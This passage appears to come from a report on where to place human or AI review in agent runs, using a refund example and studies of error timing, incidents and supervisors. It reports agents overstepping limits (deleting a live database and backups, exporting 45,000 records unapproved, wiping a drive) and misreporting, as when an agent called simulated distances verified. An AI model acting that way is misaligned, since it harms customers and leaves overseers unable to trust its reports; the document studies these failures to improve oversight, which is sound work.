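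Zhang and colleagues' results also call for some caution. Their appendix reports drops of 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points for wrong numbers at steps 2, 3 and 4, so the error's position made almost no difference. The appendix does not explain why these drops differ from the main results. The drops for reversed operations are also larger in the appendix, though they still rise towards the end.

### Starting from a poor beginning

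Other researchers have avoided artificial errors by giving a model the opening of a real wrong answer and asking it to finish. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) used AIME questions that each model got right only some of the time. For each model, the researchers picked wrong answers to ten questions, kept the first 15 percent of each answer, and had the model complete it 16 times. Accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than when the model started those questions from scratch.

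Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun, Half Done*, found that giving a model the opening of a correct answer raised its score by up to 20.2 points, while giving it the same share of a wrong answer lowered its score by up to 27.5 points. The effect was clear once they fixed the first 15 percent of the answer and levelled off by 35 percent. Adding "wait" or "however" after a poor opening to make the model reconsider recovered at most 9.2 percent.

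These experiments are better evidence for the early view, because the openings are natural and actually come first. But they don't show that every opening contained a mistake. Some may only have started on an unpromising method, which a reviewer looking for errors would have no reason to reject.

A second opinion may help more than a prompt to reconsider. In *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models*, models made several attempts at the same question in parallel, with short summaries shared between the attempts. For a model with 14 billion parameters, this cut the loss caused by a poor opening from 19.9 to 7.8 points. Training may also help. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) has models practise on the openings of failed answers so they learn to recover from early mistakes.

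*Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how the position of errors affects ratings of medical reasoning, but not whether errors spread. The researchers added wrong steps either before or after a correct chain of reasoning, and no model had to continue from them. On a scale from 0 to 1, an AI judge gave the chains an average quality score of 0.540 when the errors came first and 0.477 when they came last. These scores measure how bad the reasoning looked to the judge, so they do not show that late review is better. Zhu and colleagues suggest that judges may give more weight to what they read last, or that a wrong conclusion discredits everything before it.

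Zhu and colleagues also compared chains that began identically and then differed by one step. The second step had the largest average effect on the score, at 0.261, compared with 0.081 for the third and 0.010 for the fifth. They think the second step is where the reasoning either finds the right direction or leaves it.

Most of the models in these experiments are old or small. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models from 2025. Among the newer studies, Zhu and colleagues used a Qwen3 model to write the clinical reasoning, and *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. That small model's errors often began early and spread through steps that each followed sensibly from the last, but it could sometimes recover from the same point on another try. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*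 (2026), early errors typically lasted to the end, but the researchers examined only wrong answers, which leaves out the cases where the model corrected its mistake. None of these experiments tests a leading model of late 2026, which may recover more often.

### Where coding runs go wrong

A model that only writes text can correct its errors only through its own reasoning, while an agent also gets results and error messages from its tools, so records of agent runs are closer to the refund case.

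Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,794 runs by coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, and 1,184 of the runs failed. For each failed run, they marked where the agent made the error that decided the outcome, where it passed the point after which it never recovered, and where the first sign of trouble became visible. An AI model drafted the labels, and two people then read each run and decided the final labels, with high agreement.

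Failed runs lasted a median of 27 steps. The decisive error came at step 7, the point of no recovery around step 12, and the first visible sign around step 16 (all medians). In one run, the agent tried to enter a project folder at step 2. The command failed silently, but the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong place. The first error message appeared at step 23.

In at least half of the failed runs, the point of no recovery came no more than one step after the decisive error, although 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. "No recovery" means only that the agent didn't recover, so a person who stepped in later might still have saved the run.

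In 58 percent of the failed runs, the agent already had the information it needed, or could easily have checked it, but ignored, forgot or misread it. The most common cause, at 31 percent, was acting on an unverified assumption. Another 15 percent of failures came from neglecting an explicit requirement of the task.

The main strength of Zhao and colleagues' study is that it also examined successful runs. In 71 percent of those runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered, typically in about five steps. Successful and failed runs differed less in how often signs of error appeared (74 and 72 percent) than in whether the agent responded to them. It responded to at least one sign in 92 percent of the successful runs, compared with 37 percent of the failed ones before recovery became impossible.

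The models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025, and no combination of model and software passed more than 45 percent of its runs. Today's agents fail less often and may make their errors at different points.

### Evidence that agents had and didn't use

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of which were answering research questions. They looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. In the 88 runs from their main source, this fault came at a median of 18 percent of the way through.

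In 20 percent of one system's runs, a managing agent began by giving its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the agents answered the wrong question. This is the closest parallel to a wrong definition of "overcharged", because the team could do everything else well and still fail.

In 72 percent of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended. In 88 percent of those runs, no agent acted on the contradiction. One agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Even when an agent or tool flagged a problem, the agents never fully removed the error. They usually changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

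These figures are less reliable than those of Zhao and colleagues because an AI model did all the annotation, and Wang and colleagues don't report checking its annotations against those of humans using the same protocol. They did compare its answers with existing human labels of the "decisive" step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. The two were within one step of each other in 59 percent of the 88 runs. The AI's choice was later in 11 runs and earlier in 37, partly because it was looking for the earliest relevant fault.

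The study also includes only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents notice contrary evidence and successfully correct themselves. Some of the failures were not entirely the agents' fault. In 55 percent of the 29 runs by a system called Magentic-One, a content filter stopped the coordinating model, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

In some kinds of work, errors cluster at the end as well as the start. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 runs by agents that search for information and write up an answer. The agents used three models from 2025. AI models proposed the error labels, and human experts checked and revised them. In failed runs, the first errors were concentrated at the beginning and the end.

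The errors at the end may come from the kind of work done there. Agents searched often and rarely went wrong, but they had much higher error rates when making decisions and writing the final answer. An agent may gather sound evidence and then claim more than it supports. In the refund run, this would mean listing the right customers and then promising them too much in the notice. An early review can't catch this kind of error because the agent hasn't made it yet.

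Annotators in the deep-research study also found errors in 36.9 percent of the successful runs, not counting failed searches, tentative guesses or mistakes that the agent repaired. So an uncorrected error doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

### Why fatal errors tend to look early

Part of the pattern comes from how researchers measure it. Suppose every run has 27 steps, with the same small chance at each step of a fatal error, meaning one the agent never repairs. For 66 percent of runs to fail, as in the coding study, that chance must be about 4 percent. In the failed runs, the median position of the first fatal error would then be around step 10, earlier than the midpoint at step 14, because an error at step 20 can be the first only if the previous 19 steps had none.

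The median in the coding study was step 7, so the measurement probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. But failure also makes runs longer. Zhao and colleagues found that in 82 percent of failed runs the agent kept working after the point of no recovery, often by repairing the wrong thing. If a task needs 14 steps, a fatal error at step 7 comes halfway through. If the agent then keeps working until step 27, the same error appears to come about a quarter of the way through.

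Researchers could correct for this by comparing failed runs with successful runs of the same task. If successful runs also contain most of their errors in the first quarter, agents tend to make mistakes early, whether or not those mistakes are fatal. If errors in successful runs are spread evenly, early errors are harder to recover from. The published medians don't distinguish between these possibilities.

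### Early errors and the place of review

Zhao and colleagues conclude that developers should prevent or detect decisive errors early instead of relying on late repair. Their evidence supports this for repairs by the agent itself, since most failed runs never recovered and wasted many steps trying. The evidence for approving a plan before the agent starts is weaker, because an error at step 7 of 27 comes early in the run but after work has begun. No plan would have revealed that the command to enter the project folder would fail silently, and a clear plan doesn't stop an agent from neglecting a requirement.

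In the earlier example, the refund agent made the same sort of mistake when it switched to invoice dates at step 2. The manager who approved the definition at step 1 would not have seen the switch. To catch it early, she would have to check again after the agent had started working with the data.

Stepping in at every early error would also waste effort. In the coding study, about 433 successful runs contained an error that the agent repaired. If a reviewer had stepped in at the first error in every run, roughly 27 percent of her interventions would have been in runs that succeeded without her. The share rises as agents improve. If an agent succeeded in 95 percent of runs and still repaired an error in 71 percent of those, 93 percent of her interventions would be unnecessary. She would do better to look for errors that later steps are unlikely to expose.

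A wrong definition is probably one of these. A list that omits 700 customers is consistent with every later step, whereas an arithmetic slip can produce an odd total or clash with another figure. The earlier estimate of $20,000 for L in the review rule assumed that the agent would never correct its definition. If it corrected the definition before paying in a third of cases, L would fall to about $13,300 and the autonomy threshold would rise from 2 to 3 percent. With a 10 percent chance of error, the manager should still review the definition.

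Where an error begins also doesn't determine where someone should stop it. These studies measure whether the agent completed its task, not how much its errors harmed other people. In 92 of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the agents' mistakes led to wrong answers and wasted work but not to wrong payments. If the refund agent reads cents as dollars at step 3, a manager who checks the amounts at step 5 can still prevent all the harm to customers, though fixing the error then takes more work than fixing it at step 3.

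## When does a decision become costly to undo?

If the billing manager catches a wrong definition of "overcharged" just before payment, she protects the customers, but the agent has to redo the list, the amounts and the notices. If she catches it an hour after payment, the agent has to redo the same work, and some people also have money the company never owed them. Undoing a decision can therefore involve both redoing the work built on it and reversing its effects outside the agent's workspace. People arguing about early and late review often treat these as a single difficulty that grows steadily through the run.

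For the refund run, with invented figures, the two costs might look like this:

| When someone finds the wrong definition | Staff time to redo the work | Harm outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| After step 1 (definition) | 5 minutes | None |
| After step 2 (records) | 30 minutes | None |
| After step 3 (amounts) | 1 hour | None |
| After step 4 (notices) | 5 hours | None |
| After step 5 (payment) | 5 hours | Most of the $20,000 |

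Rework starts near zero and grows, fastest at step 4 because the manager and the agent edit the notices together. Outside harm stays at zero for the first four steps and then rises sharply. In other tasks it rises sharply at the first step, as when the security agent begins by disconnecting the payment server.

If a later reviewer would certainly catch the wrong definition before payment, a review at step 1 saves only about five hours of work. If she would certainly miss it, the early review also prevents the harm to customers. The early view is based on the premise that a decision is easiest to change before the agent has built on it. That premise is mainly about rework, and agents make rework easier. An agent can rebuild a list of 4,200 names in minutes, although someone may have to check it again.

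### Do software defects cost more to fix later?

In his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, Barry Boehm combined data from large projects at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. His curve for large projects shows the cost of fixing a defect rising about a hundredfold before the software reaches the customer. The usual explanation is that changing one sentence in a specification can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation.

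Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, 2016) found that nearly every later citation of this effect led back to Boehm's book or related work. They then tested the effect on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers had logged their working time to the minute. For each review or test, they divided the time spent by the number of defects fixed. The median minutes per defect fixed were as follows.

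| Where the team fixed the defect | Defects from requirements | Defects from design | Defects from coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | – | – |
| Design review | 10 | 11 | – |
| Code inspection | 13 | 9 | 10 |
| Test of a single component | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Test of components together | 33 | 17 | 14 |
| Test of the whole system | 24 | 13 | 13 |

The study's only statistically significant increase was in the time to fix defects from the planning stage, which rose from a median of 8 minutes in requirements review to 24 minutes in component testing.

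These results are strong evidence against a typical hundredfold increase in projects like these, but they don't rule out a doubling or tripling. Fix times varied so widely that even the rise from 13 to 33 minutes for requirements defects was not statistically significant. The slowest tenth of requirements defects took at least 42 minutes each in requirements review and at least 126 in system testing. The comparison is also between different defects, and those that survive until system testing may have been harder to find from the start.

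All the projects used a development process from the institute where two of the researchers worked, and most were small, with a median team of six people and a median duration of 61 days. The study did not account for the severity of defects. Menzies and colleagues accept that the effect may persist in very large systems, or in basic design decisions such as the architecture of an aircraft carrier.

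They also had no data from after delivery, when a defect starts to affect customers. At workshops on software defects, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that fixing a defect after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much as fixing it early, but nobody can check these figures because the raw data are unavailable. Ratios this large would make sense if they included harm to customers as well as rework. But such harm can't fully explain the dispute, because much of the increase Boehm reported came before delivery.

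### When missing information reaches an agent late

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at PricewaterhouseCoopers on how an agent's success depends on when it receives information missing from its instructions. Each of the 84 task variants lacked one piece of information, which could be the goal (such as the output format), an input (such as where to find the data), a constraint or some background knowledge. The tasks were short jobs with software tools, office work in a simulated company, and software repair.

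In some runs the agent got the full instructions, and in others it never got one piece of them. In the rest, it got the missing piece 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the way through, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." These percentages are based on the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. Each model tried each version of a task three times, for more than 6,000 runs in all. Three models did all the tasks, and a fourth did only the tool-use tasks.

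Gulati and colleagues predicted the results with a simple bound. Let V(t) be the value of a clarification at time t, and C(t) the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. Then

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)).

If full instructions raise the success rate from 40 to 80 percent, and half of the agent's actions so far depend on the missing goal, a clarification can add at most 20 percentage points. The researchers expected this share to rise quickly when a goal is missing, because goals shape everything the agent does. They expected it to rise more gradually for missing inputs, which affect only some steps and which the agent can sometimes find by itself.

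The bound assumes that an agent can't undo the actions it has committed. That is true of a sent email, but an agent can often delete a wrong table and build the right one.

The results below give the percentage of cases in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded. A case is one model on one task variant, and the number of cases is in brackets.

| Task and missing information | Full instructions | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% |
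|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal (18) | 80% | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
| Tool use, input (28) | 57% | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% |
| Office work, goal (65) | 20% | 12% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% |
| Software repair, goal (21) | 83% | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% |
| Software repair, input (24) | 83% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% |
| Software repair, constraint (31) | 81% | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% |

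In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal 10 percent of the way through was almost as good as knowing it from the start, and learning it at 70 percent was no better than never learning it. In software repair, a clarification at 90 percent still raised success from 46 to 71 percent, about two thirds of the possible gain. Under the bound, that would mean no more than a third of the agent's actions depended on the goal. It seems more likely that the agents went back and changed their code. It may also be that some repair tasks took only one action with full instructions, so the "90 percent" clarification arrived at the first action.

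In the paper's abstract, Gulati and colleagues make a stronger claim, that supplying any type of information after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never supplying it. The full results don't support this. In 22 comparisons between information supplied at 70 or 90 percent and information never supplied, success with the late information was higher in 12, equal in 4 and lower in 6. The two lower results for tool-use goals were each only one percentage point below the result without the information. The clearest harm came from late input information in the tool-use tasks, where agents succeeded in 25 percent of cases with the latest message and 33 percent without any. Elsewhere in the paper, Gulati and colleagues describe the benefit as declining gradually, with no sharp cutoff.

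The samples are small. The fall from 78 to 39 percent is 7 fewer successes in 18 cases, and those cases aren't independent because several models tried the same tasks. Agents rarely succeeded at the office tasks even with full instructions, so timing could make little difference there. They failed every office task tested for a missing constraint, whether or not they received the constraint. Supplying information led to statistically significant gains over never supplying it only for goals and constraints that were critical to the outcome, and the latest of these gains came from information supplied 30 percent of the way through the run.

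The experiment also estimated rework by counting the actions before the message that had no counterpart in runs with full instructions. In office work, these made up none of the earlier actions when the message came at the 10 percent mark, and 22 percent when it came at the 90 percent mark. In tool use, the share rose from 38 to 53 percent, and in software repair, the average number rose from 0.7 to 10.4. These figures are upper limits on rework because some of the extra actions were useful exploration.

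In the refund run, "who counts as overcharged" could be a goal or a constraint. One of the experiment's templates for constraints begins "only include those that are", which is close to what the manager would write, so the steep fall for tool-use goals may not apply to her. Constraints made no difference to success in the tool-use tasks, so the best comparison is software repair, where late information still helped. A late correction therefore looks worthwhile as long as the agent hasn't paid anyone.

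The company shouldn't rely on the agent to ask in time. In 300 additional office runs, the instructions told the agent that critical information might be missing and that it could ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of runs, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may ask sooner.

### Paying to keep a choice open

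Information is much less useful if it arrives after a decision's effects have left the workspace. Economists have studied when it is better to delay an irreversible step, starting with Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, presents a simplified version of their model, using the example of a forest that the owner can preserve or clear for farming.

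Suppose, with new numbers, that farming the land is worth $60,000 this year and a total of $60,000 over all later years. The standing forest is worth $30,000 this year. Its later value has a 40 percent chance of being $160,000, perhaps because of a medicinal plant, and a 60 percent chance of being $10,000. The owner will know which by next year.

- Clearing now is worth $60,000 + $60,000 = $120,000.
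- Preserving for good is worth $30,000 + 0.4 × $160,000 + 0.6 × $10,000 = $100,000.
- Waiting a year and then choosing is worth $30,000 + 0.4 × $160,000 + 0.6 × $60,000 = $130,000.

An owner who compared only the first two would clear the forest. Waiting is worth $10,000 more, because she can keep the forest if it turns out to be valuable and farm the land if it doesn't. This gain, called the quasi-option value, is the most she should pay for the chance to wait.

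Waiting pays only under certain conditions. If the owner would learn nothing during the year, waiting would be worth $100,000, so she should clear now. She should also clear now if she could restore a cleared forest at no cost, because she could farm this year and still choose next year, for a total of $160,000. And if the forest were worth only $15,000 this year, waiting would cost more than the information is worth.

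The billing company can pause in a similar way by holding the payments for a day while the accounts department estimates the total from its own records. The three conditions of uncertainty, irreversibility and learning correspond to p, L and d in the review rule. With the earlier figures, the pause is worth up to $1,000. If the bank could reverse all the wrong payments for $1,000, L would fall from $20,000 to $1,000 and the pause would be worth only $50, so the company might as well pay first and check afterwards. If the accounts department had no records of its own, the pause would be worth nothing.

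The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes this kind of precaution as paying a premium to keep flexibility while new information arrives, and applies the idea to environmental law in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018). The reasoning can also apply to steps that are not completely final. Davis finds in *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* that even slightly irreversible investments have much in common with completely irreversible ones. The same reasoning probably applies to payments that the company can recover only with effort.

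Keeping options open sometimes means acting at once. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, study a polluted lake where the irreversible mistake is to do nothing. If the authority controls the pollution and later learns that the lake was safe, it can allow pollution again. If it waits too long, another species may replace the trout, which then don't return even when the water is clean. The security agent may face the same problem when an intruder is copying customer records. The company can reconnect the payment server later but can't get the records back, so waiting for approval to disconnect it may be the riskier choice.

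The value of waiting varies. In a study of Costa Rican forests cited in the OECD chapter, it mattered much less than estimating the ordinary costs and benefits correctly. But in a survey of 158 people about improving a lake in Iowa, respondents would pay much less if they had to give up the chance to learn more. The company should not add a separate option value to L, because the review rule already counts the harm that a pause prevents.

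### When the chance to stop or undo has gone

Reports of real failures give some idea of how people lose that chance. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 incidents from two public databases. It counted autonomy as low if a person was involved in each contribution the system made, and high if the system made and carried out decisions itself while people delegated, approved or observed. One incident can appear in several rows.

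| What went wrong | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| People had no easy way to pause, redirect or limit the system | 45 | 36 |
| People could see the failure but had no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| People tried to stop the system or take over, and failed | 25 | 17 |
| People could not undo or repair the result | 22 | 20 |

The largest difference is in the second row, where people had no time to stop the action in 22 percent of the high-autonomy incidents and about 1 percent of the others. In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and all its backups in roughly nine seconds. In another, an agent exported 45,000 customer records without any approval step, and the system logged the export only after the data had left.

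Wang and colleagues point out that these shares don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Severe failures are more likely to reach the news, and failures a company catches internally rarely do. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly more recent, so the two columns partly compare newer systems with older ones.

The databases don't record how many actions came between the last human input and the harm, so they can't show whether irreversible steps tend to come late. The classification also groups agents whose users approved a plan with agents whose users saw only a summary afterwards. The incidents therefore can't show whether plan approval would have prevented these failures.

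The individual cases do show that an irreversible step can look routine. Google's Antigravity agent was clearing one project's temporary files when it deleted everything on a drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. The agent that deleted the database in nine seconds was working on a routine task in a test environment, but its access key also gave it control over the live system. A rule that requires approval only for payments and emails would not have covered either deletion.

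An action that looks small can have permanent effects on other people. An agent testing a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and then reported that it couldn't restore her place.

### Moving the irreversible step

Wang and colleagues conclude that reversibility depends on what a company permits its agent to do, and that an undo button can't restore what an action has destroyed. The company therefore has to prepare before the agent runs, for example by keeping backups where the agent can't delete them or by letting it create payments but not release them. Either measure limits the damage from a mistake even if no one notices it in time.

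The billing company could also pay a few customers first. Arrow and Fisher's result, which Claude Henry reached separately in the same year, covers all-or-nothing choices, such as paying everyone now or holding the whole batch. Economists later disagreed about whether it extends to choices of degree, such as how many customers to pay today. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that the preference for flexibility holds widely for these choices too, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

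Suppose the correct refunds total $77,000 for 4,200 customers, and the agent has read cents as dollars. Paying everyone would send out $7.7 million. Paying a first batch of 42 customers with average refunds would send out about $77,000, and the company would probably see the mistake on its bank statement the next morning. The batch would not reveal the 700 missing customers, so the company would still have to use the delay to check the accounts the agent left out.

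## Can a reviewer spot an early error when it is made?

Paying 42 customers first, or holding all the payments for a day, gives the billing manager time to look for a mistake, but she still has to find it. Reviewing the definition at step 1 also helps only if she spots the error. With the earlier figures, that $200 review is worth $1,000 if she catches half of the wrong definitions, but only $100 if she catches one in twenty.

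At step 5 the reviewer can compare the total with the accounts department's estimate, look up sample customers, and check the size of each excluded group. At step 1 she may have only one sentence to check, such as "customers whose March bill exceeded the price of their plan". That definition is clear and plausible, and nothing has gone wrong yet to make her suspicious, so she can't tell that it is wrong unless she thinks of the customers who had two plans in March.

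### People judging plans before the agent acts

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge and improve an agent's plans. In the study, 248 people recruited on the site Prolific worked through six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The agent wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action in a simulation. The participants were in four groups of 60 to 64 people. One group could edit the plan, one could check and correct each action, one could do both, and one could do neither.

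The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was correct and three where it was flawed. They rated each plan from 1 to 5 and asked all participants whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. The ranges below cover the different groups.

| Task | Plan quality, unedited | Plan quality after editing | People whose trust or distrust was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 11–27% |
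| Repay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 11–21% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 3–10% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 80–97% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 82–90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 75–85% |

Half of people's judgements were right, mainly because half of the plans were good and people trusted nearly all of them. Among the 127 people who could not edit plans, about 13 percent distrusted the flawed plans on average, and about the same share distrusted the correct ones, so their distrust did not help identify the flawed plans. If the billing manager caught only 13 percent of wrong definitions, her review would be worth about $260, barely more than it costs.

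Some of this trust was reasonable. The credit card plan had a flaw, but the agent still completed that task correctly 78 percent of the time without human involvement. The currency plan is a clearer case of misplaced trust. The request was for two transactions, but the agent put both into one step and so always left one out. A tutorial had taught the people who could edit plans to split such steps, but their runs still succeeded only 10 to 13 percent of the time.

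Editing improved the currency plan but made all three correct plans and the TV repair plan worse. Average quality fell from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. Editing the alarm plan reduced success from around 92 percent to under 80 percent.

Across all six tasks, the agent succeeded 54 percent of the time with nobody involved, 53 percent when people only checked its actions, 47 percent when they only edited its plans, and 56 percent when they did both. These differences were not statistically significant. Checking actions clearly helped with the trip to Japan, where the agent often picked an itinerary that conflicted with the request. People could compare the itinerary with the request and reject it, which raised success from about 5 to about 22 percent. This somewhat supports reviewing later, when there is something concrete to check, although most people still let the wrong itinerary through.

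Even with a perfect plan, the GPT-3.5 agent failed in 235 of 717 attempts, nearly always because it got the details of an action wrong or failed to produce a valid action. Current models make far fewer such mistakes and would also write fewer flawed plans, which would lower p in the review rule.

But a stronger agent would not make the remaining flaws easier to see. He et al. suspect that people trusted the flawed plans because they were orderly and covered most of the request. A better model's flawed plans would probably look at least as convincing. The reviewer would also make a larger share of their edits to plans that were already good.

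The billing manager has an advantage over these participants, who worked on someone else's tasks for about £8 an hour plus five pence per good plan or correct result. Everything they needed was in the written request or the instructions, whereas she may remember a promise to customers that nobody wrote down. The experiment didn't test whether people can use that kind of knowledge to correct a plan.

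### Displays that list the agent's assumptions

A better display might make early decisions easier to question. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined this with Magentic-UI in three studies, each with 12 employees at a large technology company.

In the first study, people used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. As with a wrong definition of "overcharged", the later arithmetic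 can still be correct after these errors.

The second study compared three summaries of finished runs. People recognised 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's process, 52 percent with a short text linked to evidence, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is only suggestive. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

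In the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new display and compared it with the old one. Each person judged eight answers from an agent using GPT-5, half of which were wrong.

| Result | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence in wrong answers they accepted (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
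| Confidence in right answers they accepted (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display's small gain in accuracy came entirely from people rejecting fewer right answers. People also became more confident in the errors they missed. They were about equally sure of right and wrong answers, so low confidence was no longer the useful warning it had been with the old display that an accepted answer might be wrong.

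These samples are too small for firm conclusions. The researchers also wrote the lists by hand, and an agent's own list might omit the assumption that matters. Still, the 54 percent detection rate is much higher than the 13 percent for flawed plans. The people in this study had a finished answer to check and could search the web, whereas a manager reviewing a definition at step 1 has no result yet.

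Reviewers may not realise how little they are checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, in which people were often unaware of their own lapses in oversight. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The participants were confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could expose the defects. In the refund run, a generic check would be to confirm that the payments add up to the stated total. A better check would be to see whether ten customers who had complained about their March bill are on the list.

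### Automated checkers and the first fifth of a run

Software that reads the whole record of a run also has trouble with early errors. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) built an AI checker to find the earliest error that decided the outcome of a coding agent's failed run. The checker uses the failed test to decide where to look. It hides most of the agent's tool output, which makes up about three quarters of the record, and reopens parts as needed.

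The test set contained 102 failed runs, averaging 52 steps each. Two people marked the decisive error in each run, and a third helped settle disagreements. To check these labels, the researchers corrected the marked step in 30 of the runs and let the agent continue, and all 30 then succeeded.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the checker identified the exact step where the error occurred in 52 percent of runs, compared with 30 percent for the best earlier methods. Its success depended heavily on where the error was: across the models tested, it located 19 to 26 percent of errors in the first fifth of a run and 54 to 57 percent of those near the middle. The checker can compare faulty work in the middle of a run with the sound work before it, but when the mistake comes at the start, all the work rests on the same faulty basis, so the quality doesn't visibly drop.

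When the checker named the wrong step, it chose one after the actual error in 81 percent of cases, with an average delay of 14.5 steps. It often chose the step where a flawed plan first appeared in the code. The equivalent mistake in the refund run would be to blame the record search at step 2 for leaving out 700 customers, although the search correctly followed the definition.

The task was easier than a live review because the checker knew that the run had failed and which test it had failed. But finding which of 52 steps went wrong first is harder than noticing that the definition is wrong, which is all the company needs. The researchers also removed runs with ambiguous instructions, so their results don't measure how well a checker would notice that an agent had misread a word like "overcharged".

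### An AI supervisor that can step in once

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether AI supervisors can rescue a run in progress. Agents in a simulated online shop compensate customers for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. The shop's files contain traps, such as an outdated policy or an innocuously titled memo that changes the promised delivery dates. An agent that overlooks the memo can calculate every later refund correctly from the wrong dates.

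The supervisor sees the run so far before every irreversible action, such as a refund, a cancellation or an email, and before the agent declares the task finished. It can replace the pending action only once per run, and it can't send the agent advice. It doesn't know whether the run will fail. Of the 87 recorded runs, 62 had failed and 25 had succeeded.

To score an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the shop to its earlier state, carried out the supervisor's action and let the agent continue five times. They also let it continue five times after its original action. If the agent succeeded four times with the intervention and once without, the gain was 60 percentage points.

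| AI supervisor | Failing runs in which it stepped in (of 62) | Average gain in success on failing runs | Successful runs in which it stepped in (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 45.5 points | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 43.5 points | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 35.5 points | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 32.9 points | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 30.6 points | 3 |

The supervisors stepped in on almost every failing run and rarely on a good one, but their interventions raised success by less than half. Some runs contained several mistakes, which one action could not fix. A supervisor could also step in for the wrong reason or at the wrong moment. Since d in the review rule covers both catching an error and correcting it, the gain in success is a better guide to d than the number of interventions.

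GPT-6.1 Sol was better at correcting failures afterwards than during a run. When it reviewed the same 62 completed runs, knowing that they had failed, its corrections raised success by 45.2 percentage points, 14.5 more than when it watched live (95 percent interval 5 to 23). Its live interventions often came too early, and in 40 percent of the runs it stepped in before the step it later identified in its diagnosis. It usually made the agent read another document or record, but the agent could still go on to make the same mistake. The three other models that did both jobs showed no clear difference between live review and later diagnosis.

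A supervisor does not have to catch an early error when it is made. In Canale and Soulis's example, an agent does not read the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 or correcting the amount at step 40 could fix the run.

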